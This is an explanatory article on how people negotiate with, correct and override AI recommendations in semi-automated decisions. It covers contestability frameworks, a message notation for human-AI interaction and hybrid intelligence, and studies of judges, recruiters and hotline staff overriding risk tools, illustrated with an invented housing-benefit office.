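# How people negotiate with and override AI decisions, and what this has to do with hybrid intelligence

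## The people, the model and the decision they share

In a semi-automated decision, a computer model produces an output, such as a recommendation or a risk score, and a person makes the final decision. Doctors, judges and welfare officials decide some cases this way. Before signing off, they can adjust the model's output, argue with it or override it, and the person affected can object afterwards. Researchers in computing, design and law have studied these exchanges under several names, including mixed-initiative interaction and contestable AI. Some also claim that people and systems can learn from each other and so decide better together than either would alone, an idea they call hybrid intelligence.

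In an invented example, a city office decides on applications for housing benefit, which helps low-income tenants pay their rent. For each application, a model uses the application form and tax records to recommend "grant" or "refuse". A caseworker looks at the recommendation and the file and signs a decision. The applicant receives a letter and may dispute the result. One applicant, a warehouse worker, earned too much last year to qualify, but in March her employer halved her hours. The tax record still shows her old income, so the model recommends "refuse".

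### How much the model decides

The office could divide the work differently. In decision support, the system only gives the caseworker information, such as a list of missing documents, and he makes the decision himself. In a semi-automated decision, the model proposes an outcome and he makes the final decision. In a fully automated decision, the letter goes out before anyone at the office has looked at the case. One office may well do all three, with automatic renewals, recommendations on new applications, and only document checks for complicated files.

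Real systems are harder to classify. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, found that most automated systems in European migration and asylum administration assist officials rather than replace them, though they can still shape the result. Between 2015 and 2020, the British Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. When a migrants' rights group and a law firm challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. The reply may have been accurate, but officers gave riskier files more scrutiny, so the sorting still determined how hard they looked for reasons to refuse. The system in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal did not make the decisions either, but thousands of families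 went into debt as a result of its risk assessments, and the authorities placed more than a thousand children in care.

Norway's immigration directorate uses a system that approves some applications for family residence and citizenship by itself, and a caseworker assesses the rest. Palmiotto describes the same design in ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation scheme, where a person must take responsibility for each refusal. The housing office could likewise send only the "refuse" recommendations to caseworkers. Some legal rights to human review depend on whether a decision is assisted or automated.

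### Who can do what

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) provides terms for the people around an AI system and the ways they can change what it does. It calls a system contestable if people can intervene at every stage from design to daily use, and if those affected can take part in a dialogue about its decisions.

The framework has five actors. The system developer builds the AI system; for the housing office, this might be a software firm under contract to the city. The human controller, here the caseworker, works with the system and has authority over its decisions. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision affects. Third parties, such as a tenants' union or an ombudsman, watch from outside or act on an applicant's behalf. Alfrink names five features that give these actors some influence over the system. The examples in the right-hand column belong to the invented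 office.

| Feature | Who uses it | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | The developer, to constrain the system | A second, independent model checks each "refuse"; if the two disagree, a caseworker takes the file |
| Interactive controls | The caseworker and, in some designs, the applicant | A screen for changing the income figure or replacing the recommendation |
| Explanations | The applicant and the caseworker | A letter with the figures behind a refusal and the rule that justifies it |
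| Intervention requests | The applicant, or a third party for her | A telephone line for asking a person to look again |
| Tools for scrutiny | The applicant and third parties | Published error rates for the model and for caseworkers working without it |

The explanation has to include a justification, because an applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs to know why the office thinks it is right. An account of how the model reached the refusal gives her little to argue against.

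### Interactive control

The caseworker's share in the decision depends mostly on the interactive controls. Alfrink lists negotiating, correcting and overriding a machine decision, and supplementing it with local contextual data. These controls give the caseworker quite different amounts of power.

In a negotiation, each side can change the outcome before it is final. Suppose the caseworker enters the warehouse worker's new wage slips. The model recalculates and changes its recommendation to "grant", with a warning that the rent on the form does not match the rent on the lease. The caseworker had missed this, so he holds the file until the landlord confirms the figure.

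Correcting a model's decision is narrower than overriding it. In a correction, the caseworker fixes one wrong element, such as the income figure, and accepts the rest of the model's calculation. He overrides the model when he replaces its output with a different decision, for example by signing "grant" while the screen still shows "refuse". Writers on contestability tend to mention correcting and overriding together. A workable way to distinguish them is to ask whether the model's output, after the repair, still determines the outcome.

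To override well, the caseworker needs both the authority to depart from the recommendation and a reason to do so. If he sees only the tax record that the model processed, he cannot know about the lost hours, and his signature adds little protection against the model's mistake.

The applicant has no power to override the decision, and a front-desk clerk may have none either. They can still have indirect control if the office lets them add contextual data. For example, the applicant sends in a letter from her employer, and the model recalculates with the new income. This control is weaker because someone or something else still decides, and it works only if the new information reaches the calculation or the caseworker.

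Alfrink also counts a feedback loop to training among the interactive controls. The developer can collect caseworkers' corrections and use them to retrain the model, so a correction to one file may affect recommendations on later ones. Without such a loop, the model would keep recommending "refuse" for every applicant whose hours an employer has just cut, and caseworkers would have to catch the error each time.

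Alfrink and three co-authors based the framework on a literature review. They searched a database for academic papers from 2016 to 2021 on AI, contestability and design, picked out passages that described something a designer could build or do, and grouped these into the five features and six development practices, such as monitoring a system after its launch. The sample was small and mostly theoretical, and many of the papers proposed measures that no one had tested. The team did not validate the framework either, leaving that to later work in particular settings. They expected it to apply well to local government services, which would include a housing office, but probably not to autonomous weapons or the shared control of self-driving cars, where the stakes are extreme or the time to intervene is short. The framework is a useful inventory of proposals, but it contains no evidence that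 an office with all five features makes better decisions than an office with none.

### From shared initiative to contestation

The idea of negotiating with software is older than contestable AI. In the 1990s, user-interface researchers argued over whether to build software agents that act for the user or better tools that leave every action to the user. Mixed-initiative interaction tried to combine the two. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, 1999) presented it as a flexible strategy in which the person and the computer each contribute what they are best suited to, when it is most useful. An early example was AIDE, a program that helped people explore a dataset by both suggesting next steps and taking direction from the user.

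In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied the idea to a calendar assistant called LookOut. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, it did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment for the user to edit.

The choice between acting and waiting follows from expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. Let *b* be the benefit of acting, compared with waiting, when the user does want help, and let *h* be the harm of acting when the user does not. Acting is the better choice when

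*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, which is the same as *p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*).

If a welcome appointment saves four times as much trouble as an unwelcome one causes, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), and LookOut should act whenever *p* exceeds 20 per cent. A more annoying interruption raises the threshold. Horvitz's twelve design principles already contain much of the later vocabulary: dialogue about whatever the system is uncertain of, an easy way to stop it, joint refinement of its results, and continued learning from observing the user.

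LookOut's decisions were easy to judge, though, because adding a meeting to the calendar was right if the user wanted it there. A caseworker's wishes do not determine whether a tenant qualifies for housing benefit, and the tenant is not the one using the system. In *Designing Contestability* (2017), a paper on machine learning in mental health, Hirsch and colleagues considered higher-stakes decisions and wrote of "humans challenging machine predictions". They reasoned that models will keep making mistakes that can seriously harm both decision subjects and the professionals who answer for the system, so professionals need a chance to step in before a prediction takes effect.

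Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020), in *Shaping Our Tools*, extended the argument to expert work in general. Their main case was lawyers who use predictive software during litigation. They argued that transparency and explanation were too weak on their own, because a professional can understand a tool and still follow it passively. They wanted systems that encourage experts to question predictions while they work. Alfrink keeps the idea that professionals should be able to challenge a system and adds that decision subjects should too.

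### What hybrid intelligence would require

Work on contestability mostly concerns protection against bad decisions. Hybrid intelligence is a more ambitious idea, and two papers supply its standard definitions.

Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) observe in *Hybrid Intelligence* that people and machines are good at different things. People cope with unusual situations and draw on intuition and empathy, while machines weigh many factors consistently and process far more data. The paper describes two common ways of combining them. AI can be in the loop of a human decision, as when a model analyses a scan and a doctor makes the diagnosis. A person can also be in the loop of the AI, usually to label data or otherwise help train a model. "Human in the loop" is now used loosely for any arrangement in which a person takes part in a system's decisions or training.

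Dellermann and colleagues ask for more than either arrangement in their three-part definition of hybrid intelligence. The person and the machine must work collectively, so that what one does depends on what the other does, although their goals need not always agree. Together they must achieve a result that neither could have achieved alone. They must also learn continuously from each other, so that the whole system and each part improve over time. Because of this last requirement, Dellermann and colleagues conclude that anyone who evaluates such a system has to measure how much the person and the machine have each learned, as well as how good the joint result is.

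Their example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat leading professionals at the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned from the recorded moves of human experts. Its later moves surprised those experts, and professionals changed their style in response. One world champion, Zhou Ruiyang, reported that players now felt freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". This is good evidence that people and AI can learn from each other, but weaker evidence that they achieve better results together, because AlphaGo played its matches alone. Nobody showed that a person and AlphaGo choosing moves together would play better than AlphaGo by itself. A housing office needs that comparison because two parties share each of its decisions.

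*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and reaches goals "unreachable by either humans or machines alone". The paper distinguishes this from human-in-the-loop machine learning by its aim of reciprocity. A caseworker who labels old files to train a model helps the model and may get nothing back. In a reciprocal arrangement, the system would also adapt to the caseworker, explain itself, and help him with his blind spots. The paper sets out a research programme and describes the results in its examples as preliminary. Its open questions include which models of negotiation suit teams of people and machines.

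The two definitions give a housing office two tests to pass, one of results and one of mutual learning.

For the test of results, suppose that the office establishes the right answer for 1,000 old applications. The caseworkers alone get 800 right, the model alone gets 850, and the caseworkers with the model get 830. A manager could honestly report that the model helped the caseworkers. The combination still fails, because the model would have made fewer mistakes without them. To pass, the joint decisions must be more accurate than the better of the two alone:

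accuracy of both together > max(accuracy of the person, accuracy of the model).

Researchers call this complementarity, and experiments are needed to show whether real teams achieve it. In this office, the caseworker and the model can each produce an answer for every application, so the goal that neither can reach alone would have to be a level of accuracy. The wording of Akata and colleagues could also suggest something stricter, a task that neither side can do at all.

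The test of learning needs measurements over time. The model should make fewer mistakes after the developer retrains it on the caseworkers' corrections. The caseworkers should decide better than they did before they worked with the model, and the clearest sign would be better decisions on files they handle without its recommendation.

Dellermann and colleagues' definition of hybrid intelligence requires people and a model to do better together than either does alone, and both to improve over time. An office can meet just one of these requirements. If the model never changes and the caseworkers never change their habits, they may still be more accurate together than either is alone because they make different mistakes. In another office, both may improve every year while the model alone remains more accurate than the two together.

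## Describing the patterns as exchanges of messages

If the city orders a screen on which caseworkers can "challenge" or "negotiate" a recommendation, the developer still has to find out who starts the exchange, what information each side sends and what the model does with the reply. In *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024) propose a notation for these details. It breaks any interaction between people and a model into messages, and builds each message from a handful of parts. They use it to describe how people contest a decision, and suggest that some combinations of messages lead towards hybrid intelligence.

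### The parts of a message

The notation borrows from agent communication languages, which let software programs exchange information. These languages mark each message with its purpose, such as "tell", "deny" or "ask-if". Tsiakas and Murray-Rust use only two purposes, which they call primitives. A sender can *provide* information or *request* it. For example, a model makes a request when it shows the caseworker a question on a screen.

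The information comes in three types. *Input* is what goes into the model, such as an application form or a setting that makes the model more or less sensitive. *Output* is the kind of result the model produces, such as a recommendation or a confidence score. *Feedback* is information about a result, such as an explanation or a judgment that it is wrong. People and models can each send all three. When the caseworker writes "grant" on a file, he sends an output, because "grant" is the kind of answer the model gives.

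A primitive first names the information that the sender wants or supplies, and then any information it refers to. Without the variable names of the full notation, a caseworker's question about an application looks like this:

`request(output, input)`

He is asking which output belongs to this input. The question changes if he also refers to an answer that already exists:

`request(output, [input, output])`

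Now he wants another output, given the application and the current recommendation, so he is asking for a change.

Four operations describe how the sender arrives at the content. *Select* picks an item from a set, such as a reason from a menu. *Map* links two items, such as an application and the answer "refuse". *Modify* replaces one item with another, and *create* makes a new one, such as a completed form. Designers can add their own operations.

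A primitive and its operations make up an action. An action with a sender and a receiver is a message, and the designer can attach notes to it, for instance that the user presses a button. One or more messages in a row form a pattern. When the caseworker replaces the warehouse worker's refusal, he sends this message:

`caseworker → model: provide("grant", [application, "refuse"]) ← modify("refuse", "grant"), map(application, "grant")`

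He provides "grant", referring to her application and the model's "refuse". The part after the arrow shows that he replaces "refuse" with "grant" and attaches it to the application.

Small changes in such a sequence can change a person's role considerably. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust describe a robot that learns to recognise emotions. A user watches a film clip, picks from a list the emotion it produced, and walks up to the robot. The robot's model predicts the emotion from the user's gait and a thermal image of their face. If the prediction differs from the user's choice, the robot asks the user for the emotion again and the model retrains on the answer. The user never sees the prediction and may not know that the exchange is training a model.

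They then replace the last exchange. In one alternative, the robot reveals its prediction and asks whether it is right. In another, the user asks for the prediction and can change it, and a further version adds an explanation. The robot and the task stay the same, but the user can now check the model.

### Two ways to change a prediction

Two short patterns show how much can depend on a single message. Both begin with a user submitting a case and end with the user giving a different answer from the model's, and they differ only in the model's message in between.

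| Message | Unprompted change | Requested change |
|---|---|---|
| User → model | request(output, input) | request(output, input) |
| Model → user | provide(output, input) | request(new output, [input, output]) |
| User → model | provide(new output, [input, output]) | provide(new output, [input, output]) |

In the unprompted version, the model returns "refuse", and the caseworker enters "grant" without being asked. In the requested version, the screen shows "refuse" and asks him for an alternative. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust compare this to active learning, a training method in which a model selects cases it is uncertain about for a person to label.

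When a user changes an answer unprompted, the system has two competing answers and needs a rule for choosing between them. The researchers suggest basing this rule on the quality of the two predictions, and add that the designer must decide how the model should learn from the user's answer. They think the user's answer should have more influence on the model's updates after a requested change.

A simple calculation supports treating the two differently. Suppose every file has one right answer, "grant" or "refuse", and the caseworker and the model make their mistakes independently. Let *p* be the caseworker's chance of being right and *m* the model's. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the caseworker is

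*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *p*)].

Suppose the caseworker is right 80 per cent of the time. On files where the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he is right in only about 17 per cent of their disagreements. On uncertain files, where the model is right 55 per cent of the time, he is right in about 77 per cent. If the developer trained the model on his answers to both kinds of file in the same way, most of his corrections on the first kind would teach it mistakes.

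The calculation ignores the caseworker's reasons for objecting, though. If he steps in unasked, he may have seen wage slips that the model never received, and his average accuracy is then a poor guide to this file. The city may also want an official to make the final decision, regardless of who is more accurate. A rule for unprompted changes therefore has to define who has authority and what counts as evidence, as well as take into account who is usually right.

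Another difficulty is that silence is ambiguous. If the caseworker leaves a recommendation alone, he may have agreed with it or not looked at it. If the system prompts him for an answer, the developer at least knows that any reply was deliberate.

### Three patterns for contesting a decision

Tsiakas and Murray-Rust apply the notation to three of the five features in Alfrink's contestability framework: explanations, intervention requests and interactive controls. They sketch three exchanges, and the tables below fill in the details using the warehouse worker's application.

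In the first exchange, the applicant gets an explanation and then evaluates the result.

| Sender → receiver | Message | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant → model | request(output, input) | She asks for the result of her application |
| Model → applicant | provide(output, input) | The result is "refuse" |
| Applicant → model | request(feedback, [input, output]) | She asks for the reason |
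| Model → applicant | provide(feedback, [input, output]) | The tax record shows an income above the limit |
| Applicant → model | provide(feedback, [input, output]) | She marks the result as wrong |

Her last message is feedback, which records her objection but doesn't change the refusal. No official takes part in the exchange. She has learned why her application failed, but she can do nothing more about it here unless someone at the office reads her feedback.

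The second exchange brings in the caseworker.

| Sender → receiver | Message | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant → model | request(output, input), with create(input) | She fills in the form and asks for a decision |
| Model → applicant | provide(output, input) | The result is "refuse" |
| Applicant → caseworker | request(new output, [input, output]) | She asks him to change the refusal |

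She now reaches someone who can change the outcome, but the pattern ends with her request. If the caseworker ignored her letter, the office would still have completed every step. A designer would have to add a reply to the pattern, and the office would need a rule requiring the caseworker to send one.

Tsiakas and Murray-Rust call the third exchange "negotiation". The caseworker sees the model's output, makes a decision, and revises that decision after hearing from the applicant.

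| Sender → receiver | Message | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Model → caseworker | provide(output, input) | The model recommends "refuse" |
| Caseworker → applicant | provide(output, input) | He tells her that he intends to refuse |
| Applicant → caseworker | provide(feedback, [input, output]) | She replies that her employer halved her hours in March |
| Caseworker → applicant | provide(new output, [input, output]) | He changes the decision to "grant" |

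This is the only one of the three in which the applicant's contribution changes the outcome before the exchange ends. But the negotiation is between two people. The model supplies an opening proposal, and its recommendation never changes. Elsewhere in the paper, negotiation means going back and forth "with a model until an agreement is met". That would require the model to produce a new output in response to new information, as it does when the caseworker enters the wage slips and the recommendation switches to "grant". A city that orders a system with "negotiation" could therefore receive either kind of system.

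The paper also claims more than these examples support. It presents human-in-the-loop patterns as a way for both caseworkers and applicants to "negotiate and even override AI decisions". In the three exchanges, the applicant can object or ask questions, but only the caseworker overrides the AI by replacing its answer. That is sensible for housing benefit, where applicants should not be able to approve their own claims.

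### From control to hybrid intelligence

Hybrid intelligence comes in when two groups of patterns are combined. Explanation patterns give the person information about a prediction, and human-in-the-loop patterns send the person's labels, corrections and evaluations to the model. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust call the combination collaborative learning and expect it to help people and systems learn from their interactions and make better decisions, "towards hybrid intelligence". They reason that people who understand a prediction give better feedback, which improves the model.

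In the housing office, the explanation might show that the income figure comes from last year's tax record. The caseworker notices that the figure is out of date and corrects it. The developer retrains the model on many such corrections, which makes it better at spotting applicants whose income has recently fallen. Meanwhile, the caseworker gets into the habit of checking the date on every income figure.

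This story is plausible, but it depends on events outside the exchange of messages. The explanation has to be accurate, the caseworker has to read it, his correction has to be right, and the developer has to use it. The messages between caseworker and model would look the same even if the developer threw the corrections away.

The systems that Tsiakas and Murray-Rust offer as examples of collaborative learning and hybrid intelligence vary on this point. In one, a user draws something and hands the pen to a robot, the robot draws a variation, and the user rates it with a button. The ratings adjust the robot's model, but the aim is to give the user ideas, so there is no correct drawing to measure progress against. Another system helps people find a sound, such as a knock on a door, in a long recording. It highlights similar passages, the user labels them or adjusts where they begin and end,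 and the model updates its search.

In the third example, a model predicts the winner of a game of noughts and crosses from a position and displays the rule behind its prediction. The user can change both the prediction and the rule. The model does not update its prediction in response to these changes, although this looks like the fullest exchange of the three because each side gives an answer and a reason. The researchers who built it were studying trust and satisfaction. The other two systems do learn from their users. The paper does not report measuring what users learned in any of the three examples.

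Even if the person and the AI were both shown to learn, they would still have to pass the test of results, and a diagram of messages cannot show how accurate their joint decisions are.

### What the notation leaves open

Tsiakas and Murray-Rust acknowledge that their notation has no formal account of how a message affects the receiver's knowledge, beliefs or intentions. One older agent language does define these effects, but they chose to record only a message's purpose and the type of information in it. They also acknowledge that the notation does not represent the model's internal processes or what happens after an error. They had already noted in the preprint that designers can write the same interaction in several ways.

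The notation leaves out details that matter to a public office. It shows who sent a message but not what the sender is allowed to do, so an override by a caseworker looks the same as one by a front-desk clerk, apart from the name. Feedback can be a detailed argument with wage slips attached or a click on "disagree", and the notation doesn't require the receiver to address either. Messages have an order but no dates, so a reply after two days fits the same pattern as one after two years. A designer could write a deadline into the notes on a message, but the office would still need a rule about what happens when the deadline passes.

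The evidence is also thin. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust reviewed existing research and rewrote eight working systems in their notation, which shows that the notation can describe a fair range of designs. They did not test experimentally whether any pattern improves decisions, and they left tests with designers and engineers for later.

A master's thesis at their university, which both of them helped supervise, comes closest to such a test. In *Develop an interface for model-informed prototyping of HAI interactions*, Zhou built a mock-up of a design tool based on the notation. In the final round, six design students used it on an invented case in which a model screens job applicants' CVs. All six completed the three tasks, and several found the sequences easy to follow because they resembled user journey maps, designers' diagrams of a customer's steps through a service.

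The result suggests that designers can learn to read and edit these messages, at least in a small group working with a simplified mock-up. Zhou did not test whether the patterns lead to better hiring decisions. The question of who makes the decision came up early in the project, but Zhou set it aside as outside the project's scope. One student objected to a task that had a recruiter examine a CV the model had marked "failed". The student thought that in most cases the recruiter would ignore the CV and delete it.

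## Overriding a recommendation

In studies of judges, doctors and recruiters, some people override a good model so often that they make its results worse, while others accept wrong answers they could have caught. In one recent experiment, the same group of doctors did both. The student who expected recruiters to delete a "failed" CV unread was guessing that people rarely override, which is only part of what these studies found. How much overriding helps depends on how an organisation sets up the control and how well the person in charge chooses which cases to override.

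### The steps of an override

The housing office must first decide what the caseworker sees and when. If he sees "refuse" at the top of the screen when he opens a file, he reads the wage slips with that answer in mind. The office could instead hide the recommendation until he has entered his own view. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large American city where judges receive a report before each hearing on whether to release a defendant before trial. The report gives two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. It also contains facts that the algorithm ignores, such as a detailed description of the charges. Judges generally make up their minds from this report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and most hearings last less than five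 minutes.

The default is the outcome that follows if the caseworker does nothing. When the screen has already filled in "refuse" and one click confirms it, overriding takes more effort than agreeing. In McLaughlin and Spiess's (2022) mathematical model of this situation, decision-makers may treat a recommendation as the default and incur a penalty for departing from it. The bail data are consistent with this model. At the point on the risk scale where the recommendation switches from release to detention, the share of defendants whom judges released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points, even though defendants just above and just below that point have almost the same underlying score. The score on the report also changes there, from 5 to 6, so the recommendation may not account for the whole drop.

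An office may also demand a written reason or a supervisor's approval. Both slow the caseworker down, but a recorded reason lets the office check later which kinds of override turned out well. For example, overrides justified by "new wage slips attached" may turn out well much more often than those justified by "applicant seemed honest". In the city that uses the bail algorithm, the pretrial officers who contribute to the report can recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to propose detention. Judges, who need no approval, overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases. Because the two groups do different jobs, the difference between these rates does not measure the effect of requiring approval.

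A caseworker also has to answer for mistakes, and he can point to the model only if he followed its recommendation. The economist Albright compared judges' bail decisions with and without algorithmic recommendations. Recommendations of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that judges bear less of the liability for a decision that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

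Overriding a recommendation can also increase the blame a person receives for a mistake. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice trials in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9 per cent of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the lung cancer case. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the abnormality, or when they were told the system's error rate.

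### When overriding raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of the model's outputs that are correct and *o* the share that the caseworker overrides. Let *p* be his override precision, the share of the overridden outputs that were in fact wrong. If the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse", replacing a wrong output always gives a correct decision, and replacing a correct output always gives a wrong one. Overriding therefore repairs a share *op* of all decisions and spoils a share *o*(1 − *p*):

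accuracy after overrides = *a* + *op* − *o*(1 − *p*) = *a* + *o*(2*p* − 1).

The last term is positive only if *p* is greater than one half. A caseworker who is wrong in most of his overrides lowers the office's accuracy, and the more often he overrides, the more he lowers it.

Take 1,000 applications on which the model gets 900 right, and two caseworkers who each override 80 of its recommendations.

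| | First caseworker | Second caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Correct outputs overridden, out of 900 | 50 | 30 |
| Override precision | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Correct decisions afterwards | 880 | 920 |

The first caseworker has some ability to spot the model's mistakes. He overrode 30 per cent of the wrong recommendations and under 6 per cent of the correct ones, so he was more than five times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. He still made the results worse, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, and he would have needed a ratio of nine to break even. In general, overriding improves the results only if this ratio exceeds *a* / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the threshold is 19. As the model improves, people therefore have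 to be better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones for their overrides to help, and they have fewer mistakes to correct.

The formula does not apply to decisions with more than two possible answers. If the model proposes a monthly payment of £310 and the right figure is £340, a caseworker who changes it to £400 has overridden a wrong output but is still wrong. When the output is a number, he can also move it part of the way towards his own estimate.

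### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. A tenant whom the office wrongly refuses may lose her home, while a wrong grant costs the city some money. Let *r* be the harm of a wrong refusal and *g* the harm of a wrong grant. When the caseworker turns "refuse" into "grant", he prevents *r* if the model was wrong and causes *g* if it was right. Overrides in this direction reduce harm when

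*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *g*, which is the same as *p* > *g* / (*g* + *r*).

This has the same form as the threshold in Horvitz's calendar assistant. If a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a wrong grant, the caseworker needs to be right in only a quarter of the refusals he changes to grants, but in three quarters of the grants he changes to refusals.

If all 80 of the first caseworker's overrides turned refusals into grants, the 30 good ones prevented 90 units of harm and the 50 bad ones caused 50. He therefore reduced total harm by 40 units, even though he lowered accuracy from 90 to 88 per cent. If all 80 had instead turned grants into refusals, he would have prevented 30 units of harm and caused 150.

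His own incentives may favour a different decision. If his manager criticises him twice as harshly for a wrong override as for wrongly following the model, and he mainly wants to avoid criticism, he will override only when he thinks the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being wrong. On a file where he puts that chance at one half, he will confirm the refusal even though overturning it would reduce the expected harm.

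Jurors in the mock trials punished radiologists for dismissing an abnormality that the AI had flagged. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that this will lead radiologists to order follow-up scans that patients do not need.

### What judges do with risk scores

To find out whether overrides help in practice, researchers need to know which of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Bail records can't fully show this, because they contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

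Angelova and colleagues got around this problem using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers extrapolated from those judges' results to estimate how all the defendants below that score would have behaved if released. They could then work out what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as a particular judge, starting with the lowest scores. They kept the share the same because a lenient judge who releases more people will see more of them reoffend even if her predictions are excellent.

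The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. On average, their overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random.

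The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in their use of facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, although that arrest had almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably who belongs to which group, so the court could not reserve the power to override for the best tenth of judges.

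A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had results more favourable to the judge. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 first-arrest cases in which the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the arrestee without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores arrestees on their age and criminal history.

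Randomisation solves much of the selective-labels problem. Apart from chance differences, both halves contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of those people in one half, they impose unnecessary cash bail on correspondingly fewer. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in mistakes between the two halves without knowing the total in either.

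The tool had little effect. The judge's decisions matched its recommendations in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge could see them and in 69.9 per cent when the judge could not. The error rate did not change measurably, and the judge showed no sign of getting better at choosing which recommendations to override. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, had also found little overall effect. It found some hints that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men the tool rated as risky.

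Following the tool every time would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mostly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested how the comparison depends on the relative weight given to the two mistakes. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge once an unnecessary bail order counted at least 1.63 times as heavily as a signature bond for someone who then failed to appear. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. They tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence clearly favoured the tool.

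The algorithm did better than most judges in one place and worse than the judge in another, but the two studies differed in how they made the comparison, as well as in place and tool. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm each judge's own release rate, so they tested only who was better at ranking defendants by risk. The Wisconsin study used the tool's recommendations as they stood, including the cut-off above which it proposes cash bail. If a cut-off is too strict, a judge can improve on it just by being more lenient, without being any better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The housing office could have the same problem. If its model refuses too readily, the remedy may be to change the model's threshold, which is easier than relying on caseworkers to overturn refusals one at a time.

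Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal justice, most of it American. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and the available studies show no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, a sentencing tool lost influence over the years, and judges departed from it unevenly. Young defendants tended to receive more lenient sentences than the tool implied, while Black defendants tended to receive longer ones. The review was not an exhaustive search, and few of the studies used strong designs, so it offers only weak evidence that judges do not over-rely on the tools.

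### Recruiters, hotline staff and admissions officers

Hiring managers resemble the weaker judges. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied employers who used a job test that gave applicants colour ratings, with green the better rating and yellow the next. One of their comparisons, described in the trade publication Carrier Management (2015), covered cases where a recruiter hired a yellow applicant although greens were available, and the firm later hired those greens for other openings. The greens stayed about 8 per cent longer than the yellows, or about a week in jobs that typically lasted three months. Managers who often overrode the test also ended up with worse hires overall.

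A manager could reply that how long someone stays is not all that matters, and that the yellow applicant was the better worker. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues examined this kind of defence in an inspections department. They tested two algorithms, and both predicted better than the inspectors did. The department's decisions did not improve, because inspectors overrode the recommendations. The overrides did not serve the department's other objectives either.

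Staff on child-welfare hotlines, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, did better. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied cases in which the score shown to staff was a wrong estimate of the child's risk. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Good override precision requires this kind of targeting, but whether precision exceeds one half still depends on how rare the errors are.

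Cheng and colleagues found that hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also reduced a racial disparity. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward, and the staff's decisions narrowed it to 9 per cent. The smaller gap does not by itself show that staff decided more individual cases correctly.

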